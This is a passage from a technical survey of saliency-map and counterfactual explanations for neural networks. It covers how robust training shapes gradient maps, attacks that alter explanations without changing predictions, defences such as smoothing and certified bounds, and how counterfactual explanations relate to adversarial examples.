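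The two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks. For small $u$, the change in output is approximately $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, and its mean square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The normal part of the noise gives $\sigma^2\lVert(I-P)\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$, and dividing this by the first mean square gives $\rho_2$. With larger noise the ratios can differ, especially if the manifold curves so much that a normal step lands on another part of it. Since $\rho_2 = 1-s^2$, it falls from about 0.90 for the standard digit network to 0.54 for the adversarially trained one.

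This theorem relates two descriptions of the same geometry, so it doesn't explain why robust training should affect the normal directions most. After all, the usual penalties treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the penalties act together with the ordinary training loss. Penalising the squared length of the gradient gives the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss} + \lambda\lVert P\nabla f\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert(I-P)\nabla f\rVert^2\big].$$

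The network needs a tangent gradient to tell the classes apart on the data, so shrinking that part eventually raises the loss, while shrinking the normal part does not. In the loan example, a very small penalty of this kind would select the projected weights (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), because they form the shortest weight vector that gives those outputs. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous version of this argument for deep networks.

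### The signal manifold

A map that follows the data may still not be useful, because realistic images can vary in irrelevant ways. If photographs of cats and dogs have backgrounds unrelated to the animal, changing the background moves the image along the data manifold but shouldn't affect the classification. Srinivas and colleagues call the background a distractor and the animal the signal, and define the signal manifold by masking out the distractor.

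They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each class its true probability, and state that its gradients lie on the signal manifold. The true probabilities are undefined off the data manifold, so they first use a generative model to spread the data distribution over the whole input space.

Their definition of a distractor is slightly too weak for this result, because it requires only that the distractor alone carry no information about the class. Suppose that two independent features are symmetric around 0, and that the probability of the positive class depends only on their product. Neither feature alone predicts the class, so either one meets the definition of a distractor, yet the best classifier needs both. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) adds the missing condition that the signal alone must give the same class probabilities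 as the full input.

Many tasks have no useful division of this kind. The digit images contain no distractor, and in a large collection of photographs the background often helps to predict the class. In such cases, even a perfect classifier's gradient might highlight most of the image.

### Three regimes of robustness

In 2023, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks, a fairly small standard type, on CIFAR10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed under tangent and normal noise. They also compared the networks' gradients with the gradient of the data's log density, obtained from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images.

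Three regimes appeared with each training method. Under weak robustness, the networks were accurate but responded strongly to normal noise, and their gradients looked noisy. As the researchers strengthened the robustness term, the response to normal noise fell while the response to tangent noise stayed about the same. In this regime, which they call Bayes-aligned robustness, the networks remained accurate and their gradients most resembled those of the data density. Under excessive robustness, the networks stopped responding to tangent changes as well, accuracy dropped steeply and the resemblance declined. The resemblance rose and fell in the same way on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

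The pattern supports their account, but the measure of resemblance is indirect. Srinivas and colleagues used the density gradient because they had no access to a Bayes-optimal classifier. The density gradient describes how the whole image, including the background, could become more typical of its class, so resembling it is evidence of alignment with the data more than with the signal. The comparison also relies on another neural network to measure visual similarity.

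In a separate, direct test of the signal, the researchers added the letter "A" to digit images as a distractor and applied noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

Later work suggests this alignment is only partial. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the set of inputs a network recognises. The overlap rose with robustness, but even for the most robust networks it was only slightly above chance. The two results are compatible because this overlap is measured over the whole input space, whereas a tangent share is measured around one image.

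### Other causes of a tidy map

Robust training changes more than the normal part of the gradient, and its other effects could also make maps clearer. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that robust networks have smoother decision boundaries, so the gradient at an input is closer to perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary. On ImageNet, the distance between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the closest boundary point they could find was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. Part of this drop may reflect shorter gradients. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the comparison evidently did not scale all gradients to the same length.

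This account and the off-manifold one can both be true, but they support different ways of explaining a standard network. Under the boundary account, the better map is one based on the nearest boundary point, which is typically an adversarial example. For model B, such a map gives (1, 10), while projection gives (1, 0).

The choice of attack in adversarial training also shapes the map. If an attacker may change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is approximately

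$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives, a penalty known to push many values to 0. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for two-layer ReLU networks trained on an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier that minimises a combination of the derivative penalty and a measure of complexity. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues also found sparser gradients in experiments with deeper networks, but they have no proof for that case.

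The proof assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in the input region, so there are no off-manifold directions. The penalty alone can therefore produce a sparse map. In the loan example, a very small penalty on the sum of absolute weights would select (0.9, 0.1, 0), while a penalty on squared length would select (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Each map correctly describes the model that training produced, but the choice of penalty determines whether taxes appear in it.

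### Does a sensible map mean a faithful one?

A raw gradient is the exact derivative however it looks, so looking sensible is no evidence that it is faithful. The map (1, 10) describes model B's response to small changes as accurately as (1, 0) describes model A's. How the gradient looks may instead be evidence about the model.

Recent work on larger models supports this reading. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduced images and gradients to edge maps and measured how well the two matched in 38 models, including large models that answer questions about images. The measure uses no attacks, yet it ordered pairs of models by robustness in the same way as standard attacks about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions within the gradients reduced agreement substantially, so the spatial pattern mattered. The paper describes a general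 theoretical link between this kind of alignment and robustness as still an open challenge.

A processed map can look sensible because of the processing. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a method that returns a random vector from the tangent space, whose maps look structured but have nothing to do with the model. They conclude that alignment with the data is at best a necessary condition for an explanation, and that a map must also pass tests of its connection to the model. Whether alignment is necessary depends on the purpose, since an engineer investigating model B needs the normal part of the gradient.

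Bhalla and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust explanations whether or not they are correct, especially when the explanations look appealing or confirm what people already believe. In a human study reported in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants rated saliency maps as more sufficient and trustworthy when the network was trained adversarially with an added step that smooths its internal feature maps. These ratings measure plausibility, so they would not show whether the network relied on predictive patterns that people cannot see.

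Changing the network can make its maps both plausible and faithful, but the maps then describe the changed network. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tune a network so that erasing distractors barely affects its output, while keeping its predictions close to the original's. If a bank used maps from such a network to explain its original model's decisions, the maps could be wrong about how the original responds to inputs on which the two differ. For the original network, an engineer could report the tangent part of the gradient and the length of the normal part. For model B, these are (1, 0) and 10. The tangent part shows what distinguishes real cases, and the length of the normal part shows how easily an unrealistic change could alter the result.

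## Can an imperceptible change to the input change the explanation?

Two images that look identical to us can have very different attribution maps, even when the network classifies both the same way. If a doctor used a map to decide where to take a biopsy, scanner noise or tampering with the image could lead her to biopsy the wrong spot without changing the network's diagnosis.

### The first demonstrations

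Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter its explanation but not its label. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They explained the images with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that traces differences from a reference input. They altered each image in up to 300 small steps, each meant to make the explanation less like the original. Of the altered images that kept their original label, they used the one whose explanation had changed most.

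One version of the attack lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third drew the scores towards a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

Randomly raising or lowering every pixel's value by 8 also changed the maps. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. A viewer would probably notice less change than this figure suggests, because the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more visibly, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

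Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map in detail. They picked two photographs at random, used the map $h^t$ of one as a target, and altered the other photograph $x$ to minimise

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert F(x') - F(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h(x')$ is the map of the altered image, $F$ is the list of all the network's outputs, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the attack preserves them. They did this with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, for 100 images with each of six methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The altered images closely reproduced their targets, so that a picture of a dog could have the map of a cat. No prediction changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

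### A ripple that reverses the gradient

A small example shows how this is possible. Let

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2), \qquad \nabla f(x) = \big(1,\ 10\cos(1000x_2)\big).$$

At (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 10). If $x_2$ moves to $\pi/1000$, or about 0.003, the gradient becomes (1, −10). The output is 1 at both points, and the sine term never exceeds 0.01. A map of absolute values would not show the change of sign. But at the halfway point, where $x_2$ is about 0.0016, the gradient is (1, 0), so $x_2$ changes from the most important feature to an irrelevant one.

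If a positive score means "accept", no change to $x_2$ alone can flip the prediction at $x_1 = 1$. The prediction is robust even though the explanation is not, which is the reverse of model B in the first section.

The gradient changes quickly because the function is highly curved. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and for a very small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

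In the example, the only non-zero entry of $H$ is $-10{,}000\sin(1000x_2)$. A finer ripple with the same maximum slope would change the output less and have even higher curvature. We can therefore make the ripple's effect on the output as small as we like while the map remains just as unstable.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the number of features also matters. In a model of the form $g(w\cdot x)$, changing every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves $w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Consistent with this, they found the smaller CIFAR10 images harder to attack than the ImageNet ones. But their simple model doesn't fully explain the attacks. The ranking of features can change only if the gradient changes direction, and this model's gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the relative scores never change. *Defense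 Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same form, with $g$ increasing, as an example of a model whose explanation is stable.

### What the curvature bound depends on

Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit on how much the direction can change. The inputs that share a given output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If $n(x)$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby inputs on the same surface

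$$\lVert n(x) - n(x')\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x') \le \beta C\,d(x,x').$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in the region, and $d(x,x')$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs that stays on the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ comes from the activation function, which for this result must be a smooth version of ReLU called softplus:

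$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the limit $\beta C$ grows without bound. This reflects the kinks in a ReLU network's surfaces, where the gradient jumps. The result also requires the gradient's length to stay above some minimum.

In the sine example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10,000. The two points are 0.003 apart in a straight line, but the path along the surface is about 0.020 long because it swings out by 0.01 and back. The bound is about 200, which is uninformative because two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. Although a small bound guarantees a stable gradient, a large one does not prove that an attack exists. The theorem applies only to the gradient, and only to pairs of inputs with the same output.

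### Smoothing the explanation

The bound is a reason to compute the map with a smaller $\beta$. To compute the explanation, Dombrowski and colleagues replace every ReLU with a softplus with $\beta$ around 1. They leave the network that makes the predictions unchanged. When a unit's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of softplus moves from 0.27 to 0.73 with $\beta = 100$, and only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 with $\beta = 1$.

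This smoothing largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The researchers also attacked the smoothed maps directly, with much less success than on the unsmoothed ones. Tang and colleagues doubt that softplus is enough, because the original attack already used it during the search. But that attack mostly used $\beta$ values between 10 and 100, while the smoothed maps used 0.8, so the two findings are compatible.

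SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect. For a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that softplus smoothing matches SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a nearly Gaussian noise distribution. In the sine example, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average score of $x_2$ is

$$10\cos(1000x_2)\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}.$$

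At $x_2 = 0$ this average is 6.1 for $\sigma = 0.001$ and 0.11 for $\sigma = 0.003$. With the larger noise, moving $x_2$ by 0.003 changes the map only from (1, 0.11) to (1, −0.11). These averages are over infinitely many copies, though. With 50 copies, the score of $x_2$ would have a standard error of about 1, as large as the score of $x_1$, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Softplus smoothing avoids the sampling error and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

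Integrated gradients also averages gradients, and in this example it is stable without added noise. With the baseline (0, 0), it gives $x_2$ a score of $0.01\sin(1000x_2)$, which is never larger than 0.01. This stability depends on the model being a sum of separate functions of each feature. Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated integrated gradients, among other methods, in deep networks.

A smoothed map describes a smoothed version of the model. This is arguably an improvement for the ripple, because $x_2$ can never change the score by more than 0.02. But smoothing can also hide a sharp change that matters. If a bank's model refused everyone with a salary below €30,000, smoothing over a wide range of salaries would turn that threshold into a gentle slope.

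### Training networks with less curvature

Another option is to train a less curved network, so that its ordinary gradient is more stable. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus activations, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a penalty on the estimated size of the Hessian. Maps changed less under random perturbations when the Hessian penalty was stronger.

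The penalty has to be estimated because the full Hessian has over 600,000 entries for a 784-pixel digit and over 22 billion for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses the exact penalty only in experiments on three tabular datasets.

A penalty at the training points can also miss curvature nearby. In the sine example, the Hessian is zero at $x_2 = 0$, yet the gradient reverses 0.003 away. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) addresses this by limiting the curvature and slope of each layer, which limits the curvature of the whole network at every input. It measures curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so that a network doesn't seem less curved just because its scores are smaller. The resulting networks had more stable gradients and resisted adversarial examples better, with no loss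 of training accuracy.

Tang and colleagues avoid second derivatives. They take a training image, move it along the direction of its SmoothGrad map, and then take a random step at right angles to that direction. They train the network to give the same output before and after the random step. If the output doesn't vary at right angles to the map, the gradient has to stay in line with it. On FashionMNIST, at the largest attack size, the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps was 0.69 with this training and 0.54 with softplus alone. On handwritten digits the figures were 0.78 and 0.71. These gains are moderate, and both datasets consist of small greyscale images.

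### Certified bounds

A defence that withstands today's attacks may fail against a better one. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute limits that no attack within a given size can exceed. They start with a range for each feature, such as every pixel value within 0.01 of the original. They then calculate the lowest and highest values each neuron could take, layer by layer, and do the same for the derivatives in the backward pass. This gives an interval for each entry of the gradient that contains every value an attacker could produce.

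If $x_2$ in the sine example stays within 0.0001 of 0, its score must lie between 9.95 and 10, so the map is certifiably stable. If $x_2$ may move by 0.004, the interval is −10 to 10, and the certificate barely limits the score. To rule out a particular false map, one finds the closest map to it whose scores all lie within the intervals. If that map is still too far from the false one to count as a success, no attack of that size can produce the false map.

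The intervals are always valid but usually too wide, because the calculation ignores how quantities depend on each other. If $z$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for $z - z$, which is always 0. This excess width can build up over many layers. A network may therefore have no certificate even though every known attack on its explanations fails, as Wicker and colleagues found for an ordinary network trained on chest X-rays.

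They therefore add the total width of the intervals to the training loss. This takes about as much computation as four forward passes, and networks trained this way were the only ones with useful certificates across their six datasets. Test accuracy fell with each 0.01 increase in the pixel change permitted during training, by about 2% on handwritten digits, 3% on the X-rays and 5% on colour images of skin conditions. The largest inputs had 2,352 features, and one of the digit networks had only two layers of 128 neurons, so these results don't establish that the method would work on large modern networks.

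Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to larger models. It computes explanations for many noisy copies of the input and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) simplifies each map to labels showing which pixels matter, then certifies each pixel's label. It treats the explanation method as a black box and compares twelve methods on the share of pixels that can be certified, localisation, and a pixel-deletion test. The guarantee applies to the simplified, smoothed map and does not make the original map more stable.

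### Which explanations should stay the same?

Researchers use "robust explanation" for several different requirements. *SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), a systematisation of attacks and defences, classifies them by how similar the explanations must be and which inputs are compared. The explanations may have to be identical, within a fixed distance of each other, or no further apart than some multiple of the distance between the inputs. The comparison may cover, for example, nearby inputs, inputs with the same predicted class, or inputs that meet both conditions.

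Some combinations of input distance and allowed change in explanation are too strict to be useful. If any two inputs less than 0.01 apart must have identical explanations, and the input space has no gaps, then every input must have the same explanation, because a chain of such small steps connects any two inputs. The training method of Wicker and colleagues carries the same risk, because its penalty is lowest when the gradient is constant around each training point. When they made the penalty very strong in a two-dimensional test, they got a linear classifier.

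How stable an explanation should be also depends on the attacker's goal. In the experiments above, the goal is to change the map and leave the prediction alone. An attacker may instead want to change the prediction without changing the map, so that nothing looks wrong, and a very stable explanation would make this easier. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that an explanation could guard against this by changing noticeably whenever the predicted class changes. A map for "dog" and a map for "cat" explain different predictions, so there is little reason to expect them to match.

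### Does a robust model have robust explanations?

The sine example shows that a model can be robust while its explanation is not, but the two kinds of robustness might still tend to occur together in trained networks, as earlier studies suggested. Wicker and colleagues, for instance, found that training for certified explanations also gave networks certifiably robust predictions. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for CIFAR10 images, the direction that changes the map fastest is nearly at right angles to the direction that changes the score fastest.

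Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested the connection by adding a second term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the map under random noise. They then attacked the maps and measured how far each one still was from the attacker's target, counting a larger distance as greater explanation robustness. The table shows their results for gradient times input with a ResNet18 on CIFAR10. The last column is the distance after the attack divided by the distance before it.

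| Training | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Squared distance to target before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 13.98 | 6.13 | 44% |
| Adversarial | 29.1% | 31.96 | 21.88 | 68% |
| Adversarial, map changes penalised | 29.7% | 11.96 | 7.96 | 67% |
| Adversarial, map changes rewarded | 29.3% | 70.16 | 36.28 | 52% |

The three adversarially trained networks resisted ordinary attacks about equally well, but their final distances ranged from $8 \times 10^{-7}$ to $36 \times 10^{-7}$. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated.

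By their measure, they also reach the odd conclusion that penalising changes in the map makes explanations less robust, because the maps of the network trained with this penalty were much closer to their targets from the start. Relative to the starting distance, the attack made about as much progress against this network as against the one with plain adversarial training, and it made the most progress against the network trained to have changeable maps. That network's accuracy on unaltered images was also lower, at 39% compared with 67% for plain adversarial training.

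The main conclusion still holds on the relative measure, since explanation robustness varied while model robustness stayed about the same. The effect of adversarial training on explanations is less clear. With adversarial training, the remaining share rose from 44% to 68% in the ResNet18 but fell from 60% to 41% in a smaller convolutional network on the same images. An engineer who needs stable explanations should test their robustness separately from the model's.

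### Accurate maps of an unstable model

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise the strongest objection to treating instability as a flaw in the explanation. The gradients (1, 10) and (1, −10) are both correct at their own points, so the difference between them is a fact about the model. A method that returned the same map at both points would be wrong about the local slope at one or both.

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual robustness tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so a poor result may reflect a weakness in the network rather than in the attribution method. The paper proposes a new definition of similar inputs and uses a generative network to produce them.

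Stability also does not show that an explanation is right. A method that returns the same explanation for every input, like the one Laugel and colleagues imagined, would have a perfect stability certificate. A stability score therefore means little unless we also know how accurately the explanation describes the model.

One way to combine the two is to require the explanation to predict the model's output throughout a neighbourhood, including at the worst point in it. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, do this for explanations that summarise a whole model with a linear function or a set of rules. They choose the summary $E$ that minimises

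$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is a set of small changes to the inputs and $\ell$ measures the mismatch with the model. They report that the summaries stayed accurate on shifted data, such as patients from another county, and were at least as accurate as those of existing methods on the original data.

In the sine example, the summary $x_1$ is never wrong by more than 0.01, however far $x_2$ moves. The gradient at (1, 0) gives the linear function $x_1 + 10x_2$, which is exact at that point but wrong by about 0.03 when $x_2$ reaches 0.003, and by about 10 when $x_2$ reaches 1. The gradient is more useful to an engineer looking for tiny irregularities in the model, while $x_1$ is more useful to someone who wants to know which features could change the decision. A constant map would fail this test because it would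 not predict how the output changes with $x_1$.

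## When is a counterfactual explanation only an adversarial example?

A counterfactual explanation is an input to the model. If the search for that input exploits a quirk of the model, the user gets the quirk as the explanation.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to help people affected by an automated decision understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. Ideally, a counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different. Much the same search also produces adversarial examples (see the first section).

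### One search with two names

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write Wachter's objective as

$$\min_{x'}\ \big(f(x')-s\big)^2+\lambda\,d(x,x').$$

The first term of Wachter's objective penalizes the distance between the score and a target $s$, which is 0 if the decision changes at a score of 0. The second term penalizes the distance between the counterfactual $x'$ and the original input $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. DeepFool, a standard attack, searches for the shortest step $\delta$ that makes $f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$ differ in sign. It therefore requires the prediction to change, while Wachter's objective trades the distance to the target score against the distance from the input.

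For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and squared Euclidean distance, both problems have exact solutions. Let $\delta = x'-x$ be the change and $m=s-f(x)$ the gap to the target score. The counterfactual objective is then

$$(w\cdot\delta-m)^2+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $(w\cdot\delta-m)\,w+\lambda\delta=0$, so $\delta$ must be a multiple of $w$. Substituting $\delta=aw$ gives $a(\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2)=m$, and therefore

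$$\delta=\frac{m\,w}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

For any positive $\lambda$, this step closes only part of the gap. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, it approaches $m\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$.

An adversarial step to the boundary must close the whole gap, so $w\cdot\delta=m$. Since $|w\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, the step's length must be at least $|m|/\lVert w\rVert$. The step $m\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ has this length, so it is the smallest adversarial step, and the counterfactual step converges to it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which weighs distance against a penalty for an unchanged prediction, also gives this step if the penalty is large enough.

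In the preprint, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) give a different condition, with $\lambda=\lVert w\rVert^2/(\lVert w\rVert^2-1)$ as the optimal weight. This value results from a missing factor of $1/\lambda$ in the appendix, and the published version uses the limit instead. For neural networks, they apply the linear result to an approximation around the input. Their bound on the distance between the two solutions is smaller for inputs close to the decision boundary.

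### A counterfactual far from the data

Suppose, for example, that two classes are equally common and have means (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.01. The second feature carries no information about the class, but a model with the score $x_1+5x_2$ and one with the score $x_1$ both classify about 97.7% of cases correctly. Their accuracy is so similar because $5x_2$ rarely exceeds 0.1 in magnitude.

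At (−1, 0) the score is −1, so $m=1$, $w=(1,5)$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2=26$. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is $(1,5)/26$, so the counterfactual is at about (−0.96, 0.19). Its second feature is 19 standard deviations from the mean. The probability that such a case is positive has risen only from 0.03% to 0.05%, so the true class has not changed. For the model with the score $x_1$, the nearest counterfactual is (0, 0), where the two classes actually meet.

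According to Freiesleben's summary, Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to decision boundaries that are tilted in this way and pass just outside the region the data occupies.

The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose a model with 784 features has a weight of 1 on the one informative feature and 0.2 on each of the other 783, which hardly vary in the data. Then $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is about 32. To raise the score by 1, the smallest step moves the informative feature by 0.03 and each of the others by 0.006, and the changes to the other 783 account for 97% of the increase. This may partly explain why the same search tends to give adversarial examples for images and usable advice for loan applications. Freiesleben adds that images of different classes lie far apart, so a nearby input with a different prediction is probably unlike anything in the training data.

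Wachter and colleagues thought a better measure of distance would help. According to *Semantics and explanation*, they suggested adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data. This fixes the two-class example. A unit of $x_2$ now adds about 150 times as much distance as a unit of $x_1$ but changes the score only five times as much, so the closest counterfactual changes $x_1$ alone and lies at (0, 0).

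The fix works only because the direction in which the data barely vary lines up with a single feature. If we rotate the data and the model by 45 degrees, both features have the same spread. The nearest counterfactual still changes one feature, but in the original coordinates it lies at about (−0.83, 0.17), 17 standard deviations from the data. Changing few features is therefore no safeguard either. *Semantics and explanation* cites work by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel per image was enough to make a network misclassify most images.

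### How similar are the results in practice?

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods on census records (predicting income), defendants' records (predicting bail decisions) and German credit applications. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset. For people with an unfavourable prediction, they computed counterfactuals with Wachter's method and with C-CHVAE, which searches through a generative model. They also computed adversarial examples with DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and NAE, which uses a generative model too.

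They then ranked the features by how each method changed them and correlated the rankings. The table gives the average rank correlations for the neural networks on two of the datasets. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Counterfactual method | Data | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's | Census | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Wachter's | Bail | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
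| C-CHVAE | Census | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| C-CHVAE | Bail | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks of the same kind changed inputs in very similar ways. Counterfactuals from Wachter's method resembled gradient-based adversarial examples more than counterfactuals found by searching through a generative model did. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are "tricking their own models".

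The experiments show that the two kinds of algorithm are largely interchangeable, but not how many of the returned points are adversarial, because the researchers did not check whether the correct answer had changed along with the prediction. If a counterfactual raises an applicant's income by enough that she would repay the loan, it is not adversarial, even if an attack algorithm would have found the same point. The researchers also let every feature change, including some, such as age, that a bank would normally hold fixed when advising applicants.

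### Why closeness to the data is not enough

The near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and NAE has a simple explanation. Both search among the codes of a generative model with an encoder $I$ and a decoder $G$. If $h$ is the predicted class, C-CHVAE solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(G(I(x)+\delta)\big)\neq h(x),$$

and NAE solves

$$\min_{z}\ \lVert z-I(x)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(G(z)\big)\neq h(x).$$

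Writing $z$ as $I(x)+\delta$ turns the second problem into the first. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the objectives are therefore identical if both methods use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. The two methods shared an autoencoder in the experiments, so correlations close to 1 were to be expected.

C-CHVAE is meant to give applicants realistic advice and NAE is meant to produce realistic attacks, but both use the same search. Restricting a counterfactual to realistic inputs therefore cannot guarantee that it is not adversarial.

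In the two-class example, a decoder that produces only points of the form $(z, 0)$ prevents the search from using the second feature to change the prediction, so the search ends at $(0, 0)$. But the decoder can't correct a misplaced boundary, as in the first section's model with the score $x_1-0.1$, where a step along the data line changes the prediction but not the correct class. The methods that enforce plausibility, covered in a later section, therefore address only part of the problem.

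### Justified counterfactuals

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose a different requirement. They call a counterfactual $e$ justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of its new class, and the model predicts that class at every point on the path. The idea is that the model then classifies $e$ for reasons that also apply to at least one real case. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a connected region that the model assigns to the new class but that contains no correctly classified training example of that class.

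To test this using only queries to the model, Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points. All the points have the same predicted class, and each is less than a distance $\epsilon$ from the next. The procedure for an input $x$ has three steps:

1. Find $a_0$, the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, and sample points uniformly from the ball around $x$ that reaches as far as $a_0$.
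2. Keep the points that the model assigns to the class of $a_0$, and group together those that a chain connects. The group containing $a_0$ is justified.
3. Extend the search outwards, one training example at a time, to see whether the other groups connect to a real example further away. Groups that stop growing without connecting are unjustified.

The result depends on the sampling. With too few points, the procedure can miss small pockets, and if $\epsilon$ is too large, a chain can link points across a gap that no path crosses. Laugel and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. One isolated point can distort this value, so they repeat the procedure. They designed it for data with few features.

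They applied the test to flower measurements, an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, Boston house prices and records of reoffending. They then ran three existing methods on the inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. HCLS searches for the most confident prediction within a maximum distance, Growing Spheres searches for the closest input of another class, and LORE changes as few features as possible. The last three columns give the share of returned counterfactuals that were unjustified.

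| Data (classifier) | Inputs with any unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average unjustified share nearby | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (random forest) | 41% | 0.05% | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons (random forest) | 37% | 7.0% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston (random forest) | 63% | 16.0% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Boston (support vector machine) | 29% | 6.1% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
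| Reoffending (random forest) | 81% | 26.6% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

Pockets without real examples are evidently common near ordinary inputs, but existing methods usually return counterfactuals outside them. Even for the riskiest inputs in the reoffending data, which had by far the most unjustified counterfactuals, at least 94% of the counterfactuals that the three methods returned were justified. Growing Spheres, which stays closest to the original input, never did better than the other two methods. Laugel and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual further from the input is more likely to lie outside a pocket, so a method can return more justified counterfactuals by giving up some closeness.

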